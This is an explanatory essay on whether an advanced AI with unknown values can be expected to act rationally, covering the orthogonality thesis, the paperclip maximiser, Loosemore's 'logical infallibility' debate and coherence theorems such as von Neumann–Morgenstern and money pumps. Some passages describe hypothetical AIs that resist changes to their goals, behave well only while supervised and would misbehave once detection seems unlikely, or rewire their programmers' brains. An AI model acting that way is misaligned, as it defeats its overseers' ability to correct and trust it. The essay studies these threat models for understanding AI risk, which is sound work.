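# Can an AI with unknown values be expected to behave like a rational agent?

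## What it means to call an AI sane and logical

Forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence often assume that a sufficiently capable system will plan well and have consistent preferences, even if nobody has described its values. This assumption of rationality lets forecasters apply detailed accounts of ideal choice from economics and decision theory to machines that do not exist yet. Critics object that a theory of how to pursue goals predicts little until the goals are specified. Some add that even a human psychopath is easier to predict than a mind whose goals could be anything.

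Forecasters may have to predict what an AI will do without knowing its goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) listed three possible bases for such a prediction. If the designers succeeded in giving the AI a goal they chose, it helps to know who they are and what they wanted. If the AI is a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited human motives, though Bostrom warns that the copying could corrupt them. Finally, some means may serve nearly any goal, so a forecaster could predict that the AI will pursue them without knowing its goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. Only this third basis could help when the AI's values are entirely unknown, and he cautions that it does not make particular actions easy to predict.

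### Goals, means and utilities

A final goal, or value, is something an agent wants for its own sake. Most people want money as a means and freedom from pain as a final goal. An agent is goal-directed if it selects actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro based his whole argument on a similar definition in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and whether the system runs on neural networks or theorem provers. Having goals in this sense doesn't require feelings. A chess program "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to winning.

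Way's *Instrumental Rationality* defines instrumental rationality as taking necessary and effective means to one's ends. For example, if a person decides to give up smoking, it would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and irrational to do nothing. Way also points out that it may be wicked or crazy to take the means to some ends. In that case, a person ought not to take them, however well they would work.

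Decision theorists make the idea exact with two numbers for each possible outcome: a probability and a utility. A utility function assigns each outcome a number that represents how strongly the agent prefers it. The expected utility of an act is then the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each outcome is if the agent performs the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

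An expected utility maximiser weights the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6. If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but encumbered whatever the weather, which is worth 5 to her. If she leaves it, she either gets wet, worth 0, or walks dry with her hands free, worth 10. Leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it has 5, so she takes it.

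If the utilities change slightly, to 8 for being dry and unencumbered, 4 for being dry and encumbered, and 2 for being wet, she still ranks the three outcomes in the same order. But leaving the umbrella at home now has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, compared with 4 for taking it, so she leaves it.

This reversal matters for forecasting. An observer could know that the walker is perfectly rational, what odds she assigns to rain and how she ranks every outcome, and still mispredict her behaviour because they don't know how *much* she minds getting wet. If an AI's values are unknown, the observer doesn't even know the ranking. The formula applies equally well to a walker who loves getting wet and one who hates it. *Utility function*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, notes that nothing in the theory of expected utility makes chocolate ice cream worth more than vanilla.

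### Senses of "sane"

Someone who calls an AI sane may mean only that it chooses effective ways to reach its goals. Or they may mean that its preferences are consistent with one another, or that it has values other people can make sense of. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which causes much of the disagreement about rational AI.

Consistency is the meaning closest to "logical". Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, observe that many textbook cases of irrationality involve mental states that fail to cohere. One example is a man who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. Preferences can fail in a similar way. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. He would always rather be in another city, so he drives in circles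 and burns fuel without becoming better off by his own standards. An agent is coherent if its preferences do not defeat one another in this way.

The traveller also shows that coherence and skill at choosing means are different things. He may find the fastest road on every leg of his pointless loop, while a person with perfectly ordered preferences may be hopeless at satisfying them. The distinction is not sharp, since philosophers can also treat failing to intend the means to one's own end as a form of incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* discusses this treatment too. It separates the question of whether attitudes fit together from the question of whether an agent has any reason to hold them in the first place. Recognisable values bear on the second question.

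The British moral philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Given a choice between mild pain on Monday and agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on that. He says only that the man might be flawless at prediction and planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for working out what an agent will do. (When Tuesday arrives, the man minds the pain like anyone else, so his preferences can be orderly at each moment and still conflict over time.) A reader who uses "rational" as Parfit did, and learns that advanced AI will be "rational", will conclude that its goals must make some kind of sense, but Bostrom's usage doesn't support that conclusion.

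### The paperclip maximiser

The standard example of an agent that is sane in one way and not in another comes from Bostrom's 2003 paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Its well-meaning programmers had made a mistake in designing its goal system. The machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal.

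This agent does extremely well by the test of instrumental rationality, because it works out what paperclips require and obtains it. It is also coherent. If its utility function is the number of paperclips, then every outcome has a place on a single scale, so its preferences cannot run in a circle as the traveller's preferences among cities do. If outcome A contains more paperclips than B, and B more than C, then A contains more than C. But the machine has no values that a human being could share or sympathise with. A logician would find no mistake in its reasoning, and better reasoning alone would not make it care about people.

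*Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, explains that paperclips were chosen deliberately, because anyone is very unlikely to program that goal and because it carries little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. The example shows that it is possible for an agent to be sane in one sense of the word and not in another. It does not estimate how often this would happen in the systems engineers actually build.

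### What holds an agent back

A related confusion attaches to the claim that a rational agent is "constrained" and therefore predictable. Constrained by what?

Logic constrains every agent's means and consistency, but it hardly constrains the agent's goals. A coherent agent cannot have the traveller's preferences, and no agent can carry out a plan that contradicts itself. But an agent can want to count the grains of sand on a beach forever without breaking any rule of inference.

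An agent's own values constrain it in a different way, by making some actions unattractive to it. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom gives the example of a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you. He was never your friend, because a person who cares about you also wants to keep caring. Similarly, if an agent's top goal is X, and becoming an agent that wants Y would make X less likely, then it has reason not to change. This restraint works even when nobody is watching. The argument applies whatever the goal is, so a paperclip maximiser has the same kind of reason to keep its goal as a friend has to stay friendly. Bostrom limits the argument to agents with a clearly identified top goal, and remarks that humans, with their competing drives, may not have one.

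Outside penalties are the remaining kind of constraint, and they work only while the expected penalty exceeds the gain. Suppose an AI would gain 6 units of utility from a forbidden act and lose 50 if detected. If it puts the chance of detection at one in ten, the expected penalty is 5 and the act is worthwhile. At one in five, the expected penalty is 10 and the AI refrains, though its values are the same. Bostrom describes this pattern on a larger scale with a machine that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi. People might arrange matters so that its best strategy is to promote human welfare. But if it later expected more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn".

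An AI that leaves a customer's money alone might care about the customer, or might only expect its operators to catch it if it stole. These two AIs would behave alike under supervision, but a forecaster should expect opposite behavior from them once supervision ends. Describing both as "constrained by rationality" leaves out their motives, which the forecaster most needs to know.

### The orthogonality thesis

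The separation of skill from values is usually called the orthogonality thesis, a name Bostrom gave it in 2012. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, meaning skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. The word "orthogonal" suggests a graph with intelligence and goals on perpendicular axes, where nearly every point describes a possible agent.

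He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligence any goal they liked, or tell us which goals are likely. If the thesis is right, we can't conclude that a system must want something sensible just because it is very intelligent. Whether it is right depends on whether a rational agent would recognize an absurd goal as absurd and drop it.

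The thesis grew out of a discussion already under way in 2008. That year, Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them, and that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as economic utility functions. He expected rationality because rivals can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences, and a system that could inspect and rewrite itself would have reason to fix every such weakness, including ones nobody had exploited yet. Much of the later literature starts from this argument for the rationality assumption.

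*AI prediction case study 5*, by Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, accepts that an AI *could* develop as Omohundro describes, but finds that extra assumptions are needed to claim that it very likely *would*. Calculating the expected utility of every action takes too much computation for any real system. An agent with vaguely defined values might reasonably fear that forcing them into one formula would permanently lose some of them. People are certainly not expected utility maximisers, yet they mostly avoid blatant and repeated exploitation. The paper still treats Omohundro's picture as a useful simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics, because a designer can use it to explain where a given system would behave differently. That seems about right, though the model provides only a baseline, and evidence about a particular machine has to come from elsewhere.

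Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued in the same year that possible minds vary far more than human ones. *Mind design space*, a reference entry on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that a random human almost certainly has emotions such as happiness and anger, can see and hear, and speaks a language. Humans have these traits in common because they share an evolutionary history. Yudkowsky asked readers to picture the space of all possible minds, with humanity as a tiny dot and "AI" covering nearly everything else. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, he suggested, the claim that "all minds do X" has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about all AIs, but a weaker guide to any actual system, because engineers do not pick minds at random, and the way they build and train a system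 narrows the range.

### The cold calculating machine

Many people believe AI will be logical because of a stereotype rather than any of these arguments. They assume that because computers calculate, an artificial mind must be cold, literal and incapable of surprise. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls this mechanomorphism and treats it as the counterpart of the more familiar mistake of crediting machines with human feelings. Someone who expects an overworked AI to seek revenge is assuming it has human emotions, while someone who expects it to plough on like a runaway lawnmower, never grasping what its operators meant, is assuming that a machine cannot understand. The essay rejects both inferences, even where they support its own pessimistic view of AI.

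In a 1989 interview, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because a machine would lack intuition and imagination. In February 1996, in the first game of their match, the IBM computer Deep Blue offered him a pawn for no immediate gain that he could see. He called it "a wonderful and extremely human move", of a kind he had believed no computer would make. Kasparov won that match and lost the rematch in 1997. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and only a rather crude way of judging a position. But it searched enormous numbers of continuations, and the long-term value of a damaged pawn structure showed up in the results. Kasparov had expected a machine to play like a human without intuition or imagination, but Deep Blue found good moves in a different way.

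An AI may also be less logical than the stereotype suggests. Bostrom's 2003 paper says that artificial minds may easily avoid some human errors and biases but run a greater risk of mistakes that "not even the most hapless human would make". A system that runs on logic circuits need not reason logically, because a whole need not share the properties of its parts. Anyone who expects an AI to choose its means well or keep its preferences consistent needs a reason based on how that AI was developed or how it behaves.

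## Would a rational agent discard an absurd goal?

The orthogonality thesis implies that an AI could be extremely intelligent and still have an absurd goal. Many people doubt this because they think a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to see that its goal was silly, or that its makers had meant something else, and would drop it. If they are right, a forecaster who knows only that an AI is intelligent can rule out a large class of goals.

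### The nanny and the dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore of Wells College turned this reaction into an argument. He was attacking stories about AI going wrong. In one, from a 2012 *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus, an all-powerful computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. In another, by Yudkowsky, programmers train an AI to treat smiling human faces as the sign of happiness, and once it is powerful enough it fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. In a long-running dispute with Yudkowsky about this story, Bill Hibbard objected that it needs an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

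In Loosemore's version of the argument, an AI able to overpower humanity would have to understand the world very well, including its own workings. It would know that abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short, so its reasoning sometimes leads to mistakes.

Now its programmers see the dopamine plan and tell the AI that this is nothing like what they intended and that a design error must have produced it. Loosemore thinks the AI could carry on regardless only if something in its design made it treat its own conclusions as beyond question. He calls this assumption the "doctrine of logical infallibility". An AI that followed the doctrine could still be unsure about many things, such as whether it will rain. But once its reasoning engine had reached a conclusion, it could not consider that the engine might be wrong.

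A system that knows it is fallible but has to act as if it were infallible contains a contradiction. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper posted on LessWrong in 2015, Loosemore asks why such an AI would ignore inconvenient evidence only on this one occasion. He thinks it more likely that the AI would have done so throughout its development and never learned enough to become dangerous. If it did become that intelligent, he expects it would notice the contradiction and change its own design, moving towards "swarm relaxation", in which a system decides by satisfying a very large number of weak constraints at once, as he believes human minds do. The system would then reject a plan that clashed with most of what it knew.

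The argument is right that a dangerous AI has to be able to correct its beliefs. If the nanny refused to believe tests showing that its drips contained salt water, its plan would fail and it would be no threat to anyone. But the argument also treats the nanny's goal as a belief that evidence can correct, which is doubtful.

### Knowing about a mistake and caring about it

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader agreed that the doctrine was crazy but denied that Yudkowsky believed it. In Yudkowsky's story, the AI listens to the protest, updates its beliefs, and fully understands that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. It "just won't care", because they built it to want human happiness as the code defines it, rather than what they want.

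A commenter on Loosemore's longer version made the same point with an example. Programmers write an AI that maximises "benevolence", which the code defines by a formula called B001, but they would have preferred a different formula, B002. A superintelligent AI may work this out. The commenter asked why it would then rewrite itself to maximise B002, since the change would be a loss by B001, the only standard it has.

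Suppose B001 measures a chemical in people's brains, and that putting everyone on the drip scores 100 while helping people in ordinary ways scores 60. Suppose also that, after hearing the protest, the AI thinks its programmers would approve of the drip with 1 percent probability and of ordinary help with 95 percent probability. If the AI's utility is the B001 score, it chooses the drip, because 100 is more than 60 and the programmers' approval doesn't affect the calculation. If its utility is instead 100 when the programmers approve and 0 when they don't, the drip has an expected utility of 1 and ordinary help has an expected utility of 95, so it chooses ordinary help. The two AIs choose differently even though they have the same beliefs and neither makes a mistake in reasoning.

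Learning that someone installed a goal by mistake gives an agent a reason to change it only if the agent already cares what that person intended. Humans relate to evolution in a similar way. People who learn that sexual desire evolved because it led to children do not usually conclude that using contraception is a mistake.

An AI can still find out that it has misunderstood its goal. As another participant in the LessWrong discussion pointed out, if its goal is to do whatever its programmers say will make humans happy, it may discover that it misread their statements, and it will then change course. But no argument would persuade it to listen to all of humanity instead of its programmers. This participant suggested that Loosemore should have used the term "value infallibility". An AI can accept that its logic and its facts may be wrong but have no way to conclude that its goal is wrong.

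### Loosemore's clarifications

Loosemore answered that his critics had misread the doctrine. He meant it only as a label for what the AI does in these stories, which is to act despite knowing of massive evidence that the action contradicts its stated goal. He saw little difference between an AI that does something dumb because it thinks it is right and one that knows the action is dumb but is compelled to do it anyway.

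But his argument depends on that difference. An AI that considers itself infallible while knowing that it makes mistakes has contradictory beliefs, but an AI can know that its programmers chose the wrong goal and pursue it anyway without contradicting itself. The drip is inconsistent with what the programmers meant by "make people happy", but it is consistent with B001. If the doctrine is only a label for the AI's behaviour, the AI no longer has the contradiction that was supposed to make it redesign itself.

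Loosemore also reminded his critics that the stories are about engineers who did their best to build a friendly AI and failed, so nobody can object to a safeguard he proposes by saying that the engineers might leave it out. This is fair, and it damages some of the stories. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose code makes it check whether its programmers are satisfied, and suggested that it might rewire their brains to satisfy them. Loosemore asked why it didn't have to check with them before the rewiring. If the check comes before every action and ranks above efficiency, that disaster doesn't happen. However, the AI then abandons its plan because engineers succeeded in making it prioritize their intentions, and a less intelligent AI with the same priorities would have abandoned it too. A critic added that the stories are only illustrations. There may be many other ways to fail, and engineers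 can't expect to think of them all in advance.

Loosemore then questioned the line between final goals and means. Everyone agrees that an agent will revise a means that stops serving its purpose. He suggested that engineers could therefore make friendliness a means to a vaguer and more generous final goal that includes warnings against going to extremes. Or they could stop giving final goals special status and rely on many contextual constraints to keep the system on course. A critic replied that the vague goal comes close to telling the machine to "do it right", which leaves the hard part undone. The constraints have a similar problem, because however many there are, people's objections won't count unless at least one constraint gives them weight.

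One of the critics went too far in the other direction by arguing that every AI must have a fixed value, because if it can change what it values, the process it uses to do so is its real value. Another participant answered that this uses the word "value" too broadly. When a paperclip machine crashes because of its code, nobody says that it had the goal of crashing. Whether an AI has a stable goal depends on how engineers build it. Loosemore was right to insist that a goal written out in logical statements is only one possible design, and today's large language models, which are neural networks, don't have a goal written that way. A system with looser goals might well drift away from an absurd goal as it learned more about the world, but it might also drift away from a sensible one.

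By the end of the discussion Loosemore conceded that some planning mechanisms "absolutely would" produce the crazy behaviour. He was not worried, because he expected such systems to behave erratically throughout their development and never become clever enough to outwit humanity. This is now a prediction about engineering, and it relies on the fault showing up early. It probably will if the AI reasons badly, but an AI that reasons well about a slightly wrong goal may appear to behave well for a long time. For example, an AI nanny with the goal of raising happiness can do so only by being pleasant and useful while it has no way to put drugs into people's bloodstreams.

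### Armstrong's defence of orthogonality

None of this establishes that a highly capable agent with a stable, absurd goal could exist. Stuart Armstrong argued in *General Purpose Intelligence* that, with exceptions much like Bostrom's, highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any goal.

Armstrong starts from AIXI, a mathematical design for an ideal agent that maximises a reward signal. The design works the same way whatever the reward is for. No computer could run AIXI, so he uses something like it as an imaginary engineer. He gives the engineer a goal G and asks it to design a machine that could exist in the real world and would pursue G. If the engineer can succeed, then a real agent with goal G is possible, even though the engineer itself is not. Anyone who denies that such an agent is possible has to say that the engineer must fail, that a human society with huge resources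 and a million years to work on the problem would also fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce the agent. These claims are very implausible for a goal like maximising paperclips.

Armstrong then argues that engineers who could build a human-level AI could presumably give it any goal that some human has had, and humans have had a huge variety of goals. People will do an even greater variety of things as means to their goals, particularly when their lives are threatened, and the threat doesn't make them any less intelligent. So engineers could combine a capable planner, whose overriding goal is its own survival, with a simple program that erases the planner if it fails to promote G. The combined system would work for G, however strange G was.

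His best argument concerns superintelligence. An oracle is an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of possible actions. If a human-level AI with goal G asked an oracle about each of its options and picked the one that best achieves G, the two would together be a superintelligent agent with goal G. So anyone who thinks that all superintelligences would end up with decent goals must also think that nobody could ever build an oracle.

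Every superintelligence has to be able to predict the results of its actions and compare them. A critic who replies that a wise enough oracle would refuse to help with an atrocity would have to explain why only agents with certain goals have this skill, and why they would lose it if their goals changed. The critic would also have to explain why designers who wanted G, and knew their AI might drift towards morality, could find no way to prevent the drift.

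Like Bostrom, Armstrong doesn't present his claim about which agents can exist as a forecast of which ones will. He says that his arguments make the thesis more likely for the agents humans could build, but don't prove it. The arguments are stronger against the claim that all superintelligences would share a few goals than against the more modest claim that there are some kinds of goal human engineers couldn't give an AI. A particular team will build the first advanced AIs with particular methods, and will probably aim for a narrow range of the possible goals. The team may miss that range, and Armstrong points out that its errors could scatter the AIs' goals more widely, and that there is no obvious reason for those goals to cluster around morality.

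How often capable agents will have absurd goals is therefore a separate question. A programmer could make a superb chess program try to lose by reversing the way it scores positions, but we can't infer from this how many chess programs try to lose.

### Moral rationalism

Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals, but some philosophers think that reason involves more than this. Moral rationalism is the view that reason alone supplies moral motives. If it is true, an agent that reasoned without error would recognise that it ought not to drug people against their will, and this would move it to refrain, whatever it had wanted before. The tradition goes back to Immanuel Kant, and Christine Korsgaard is one of its leading modern defenders. Alan Gewirth argued that an agent is consistent only if it respects the freedom and well-being of all other agents. David Hume, by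 contrast, thought that reasoning can tell people how to get what they want, but that it moves them only if they already have some desire.

Moral rationalism is easily confused with moral internalism, the weaker view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. The economist Bryan Caplan (2016) replied to a short statement of the orthogonality thesis by Yudkowsky, which included both "AIs are not automatically nice" and "moral internalism is false". Caplan agreed with the first claim and assumed that the rest meant roughly the same thing. But even if internalism were true, an AI could be indifferent to people as long as it made no moral judgements of its own. It might predict exactly what humans will call wrong, as an anthropologist can describe a taboo without sharing it. Correct reasoning would guarantee good behaviour only if it led every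 agent, whatever its initial goals, to make moral judgements and act on them.

Allan Gibbard objected to Korsgaard that there could be a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. A rationalist has to find a fault in this man's reasoning as well as in his character. If he claimed that his cruelty was justified, the rationalist could ask for the justification and perhaps catch him in a contradiction. But he may simply want people to suffer, without claiming that this is justified. Philosophers have not settled whether such a man must be irrational, and psychopaths, the real people they cite most often, are hard to interpret.

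Even if moral rationalism is true, a forecaster could not assume that an AI would discard an absurd goal. The AI might plan as well as Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and still be poor at whatever part of reason reveals moral truths.

### From coherence to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tried to derive ethics from premises that Bostrom already accepts. He begins with the difficulty of specifying a goal exactly. An order to maximise paperclips doesn't settle whether staples count, or paperclips in a computer simulation, or paperclips that will never hold paper because the machine has used it all up. Programmers can't supply every answer in advance, so the AI will have to learn what its final goal is.

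But it is not obvious that an agent can learn a final goal. It learns which means to use by checking whether they serve some further goal. If it checks its final goal against a standard in the same way, then that standard was already its real final goal. If it has no standard, any change to its goal is arbitrary. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma. He suggests that the agent can use coherence as its standard, filling in a vague final goal in whichever way best fits everything else it believes and wants. He argues that coherence is substantial enough to guide the agent's reasoning but too formal to count as a goal. People seem to reason in a similar way when they try to find out what they really want.

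Petersen then argues that a coherent agent must be able to cooperate with its future selves. He uses Sharon Street's example of Hortense, who has the same indifference to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anaesthetic. She knows that she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital.

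A piece of software's future self may be a copy or a redesigned descendant, connected to it by a shared goal. Bostrom calls such a series a "teleological thread". Petersen extends the thread backwards. The AI's designers had purposes when they made it, so it should count them as its predecessors and interpret its goal in light of their purposes. Those purposes are bound up with other people's, and no sharp line separates one thread from another. In making its goals cohere, the AI would end up taking everyone's goals into account, so it would make paperclips that people could use. Petersen thinks taking everyone's goals into account in this way is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

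The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors back to its designers. An agent has a reason to keep its successors loyal, because what they do will affect how far its goal is achieved, but it has no such reason to honour what its designers once wanted. It can know their purposes in detail and treat them only as facts about the past, as the machine that maximises B001 does. Coherence doesn't require it to be impartial either, since other people's goals can conflict with its own without creating any conflict within it. Petersen's best answer is that an AI still working out its goal has no settled aims to protect and has to look for guidance somewhere. Its designers' intentions are a natural place to look, but whether it looks there depends on how the designers set up its learning.

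An AI with a simple goal would not need to look anywhere for missing details. Suppose its programmers specify one paperclip exactly, including the alloy, the shape and the permitted range of sizes, and its goal is to maximise the number of objects that match. Staples don't match, and matching objects count even if there is no paper left to clip. The AI always wants the same thing, so it never has to work against itself as Hortense does, and it can share its goal with any number of copies.

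Petersen admits that if a goal like this could drive a superintelligence, "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, a personal estimate rather than a calculated one. He also wonders whether any superintelligence could have so simple a goal, since a revolution in its understanding of physics might force it to work out again what the goal referred to. That could happen, but the AI could then choose the closest equivalent in the new physics without considering anyone's interests. The formal conditions for consistent choice would not prevent this, because they only require an agent's preferences to be consistent with one another.

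## What consistent choice rules out

The formal conditions for consistent choice come from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns agents that choose between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A 30 percent chance of tea and a 70 percent chance of coffee is a lottery, and so is a guaranteed cup of tea.

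### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y. Write X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X, which means that X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. If both hold, the agent is indifferent. Finally, write pX + (1 − p)Z for the lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Completeness: for all lotteries X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. The agent can compare any two things.
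- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any Z and any p between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of the same third thing to both sides doesn't change the preference.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z. No outcome is so good or so bad that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

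Someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, to turn one dollar into two violates continuity.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a utility so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. An agent that breaks any one of the axioms has no such utility function.

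The theorem makes preferences much easier to describe. With ten outcomes, there are 45 pairs to compare and infinitely many lotteries, but ten numbers are enough to determine every choice. The agent need not represent these numbers internally. Doubling all of them, or adding a million to each, doesn't change any choice.

### Money pumps

None of this explains why an agent would satisfy the axioms. The usual argument is that an agent that breaks them can lose money to anyone who knows its preferences. This happens through a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one at a time but that together leave it worse off.

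Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with C and one dollar. It pays a penny to get B, another to get A, and a third to get C back. It now has C and 97 cents. After 33 rounds it has C and one cent. No utilities fit these preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

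Yudkowsky tells the same story with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He says such an agent follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy, such as keeping the original slice, would have been strictly better for it. The loss need not be money, since an agent like Omohundro's traveller wastes time and fuel even if nobody takes its money.

The argument applies to amounts as well as rankings. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 apples fewer than she started with. She lost them because she traded at inconsistent rates, giving 4 apples for each orange and then accepting 2 or 3. She would have lost nothing if she had used the same rate, whatever it was, for every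 trade.

A money pump based on the Allais paradox also exploits agents that violate independence. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is 0, the utility of $1 million is 1, and the utility of $5 million is v, then the first preference requires 1 > 0.9v, so v must be below 10/9, while the second requires 0.45v > 0.5, so v must be above 10/9.

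Yudkowsky imagines exploiting these preferences with a switch that starts on the $1 million option. In one minute he will flip a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails the player gets whatever the switch is set to, either the certain million or the 90 percent chance of $5 million. Before the flip, the player is choosing between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million option. If the coin lands tails, the player can now have the million for certain, and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player has paid Yudkowsky two cents to return the switch to its original setting, but only because the player didn't foresee the second payment when making the first.

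### Why a capable AI might look coherent

These examples persuaded Yudkowsky that the right default is to picture an advanced AI as maximizing expected utility. He thinks many different theorems support this picture and no rival theory has comparable support. He admits that his examples are informal arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation.

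He doesn't think the limits on an AI's computation will help humans spot inconsistencies in its preferences. A powerful AI may still make some circular choices, because avoiding them would take too much computation even for it. But humans can compute far less, so we won't notice them either. If we could see a way to take the AI's money, it could presumably see it too and stop us. The AI will therefore look to us as if it has consistent preferences.

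This claim describes the AI's outward behaviour and leaves open what goes on inside it. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. If he succeeds, he will act as though he puts a consistent price on a life, at least when each option is small compared with the budget. He may accept every option costing less than $500,000 per life and reject every option costing more than $600,000. An observer could say that his price is $510,000 or $590,000, though Robert may think it indecent to name a price.

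The argument is good for an AI that is better than people at every kind of choice people can check. It is weaker for a system with uneven abilities, which might design a better aircraft than any engineer and still make contradictory choices that people could easily spot. Researchers can measure the consistency of existing language models without relying on this argument.

### Any behaviour maximises something

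In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out a problem with treating coherence as a prediction. Take any agent, and let h be the history of the world so far and a an action. Define its utility function as follows:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would do a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets the maximum score at every step by doing what it does. This is true of a robot that just twitches, and of an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". It is also true of the money pump's victim, which paid three pennies to go from C back to C, so by this measure that agent is an expected utility maximiser too. It scores 3 over its three trades, and would have scored at most 2 if it had refused any of them.

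The money pump and Shah's construction rely on different definitions of an outcome. If the agent cares only about what it holds at the end, C with 97 cents is worse than C with a dollar. If it cares about the whole history, "C after three trades" is a different outcome from "C all along", and the agent may prefer to make the trades. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays again to fly home. The airline has not exploited this person, who wanted to spend some time in Paris and then go home.

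Shah concluded that we cannot infer from coherence alone that an AI will be goal-directed. The familiar worries about advanced AI, such as that it will gather resources or resist shutdown, depend on it caring about some fairly simple feature of the future. A twitching robot satisfies every axiom and does none of these things. Shah accepted that nobody would build a superintelligence that only twitches, but he argued that this is a fact about what people want from machines, and that anyone arguing that advanced AI is dangerous needs to state it as a premise.

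That premise is easy to supply. If a company trains an AI by rewarding it for results, the training will penalise any habit of going in circles and will tend to remove a preference for circular histories. Advanced systems may well come to pursue goals this way, but this argument is about training and does not depend on von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

### When the description is useful

Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepts Shah's logic but thinks it misses that a utility function defined as "whatever the robot does" can't be used to predict what the robot will do. He compares explaining behavior with such a function to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it.

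Fernandez suggested that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to model it as an expected utility maximiser. Two programs could predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the entire universe, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and selects the movement that best satisfies the robot's supposed utility function. The second program is far longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. A chess program is goal-directed, because asking what move would help it win is usually a much quicker way to predict its next move than going through its code by hand.

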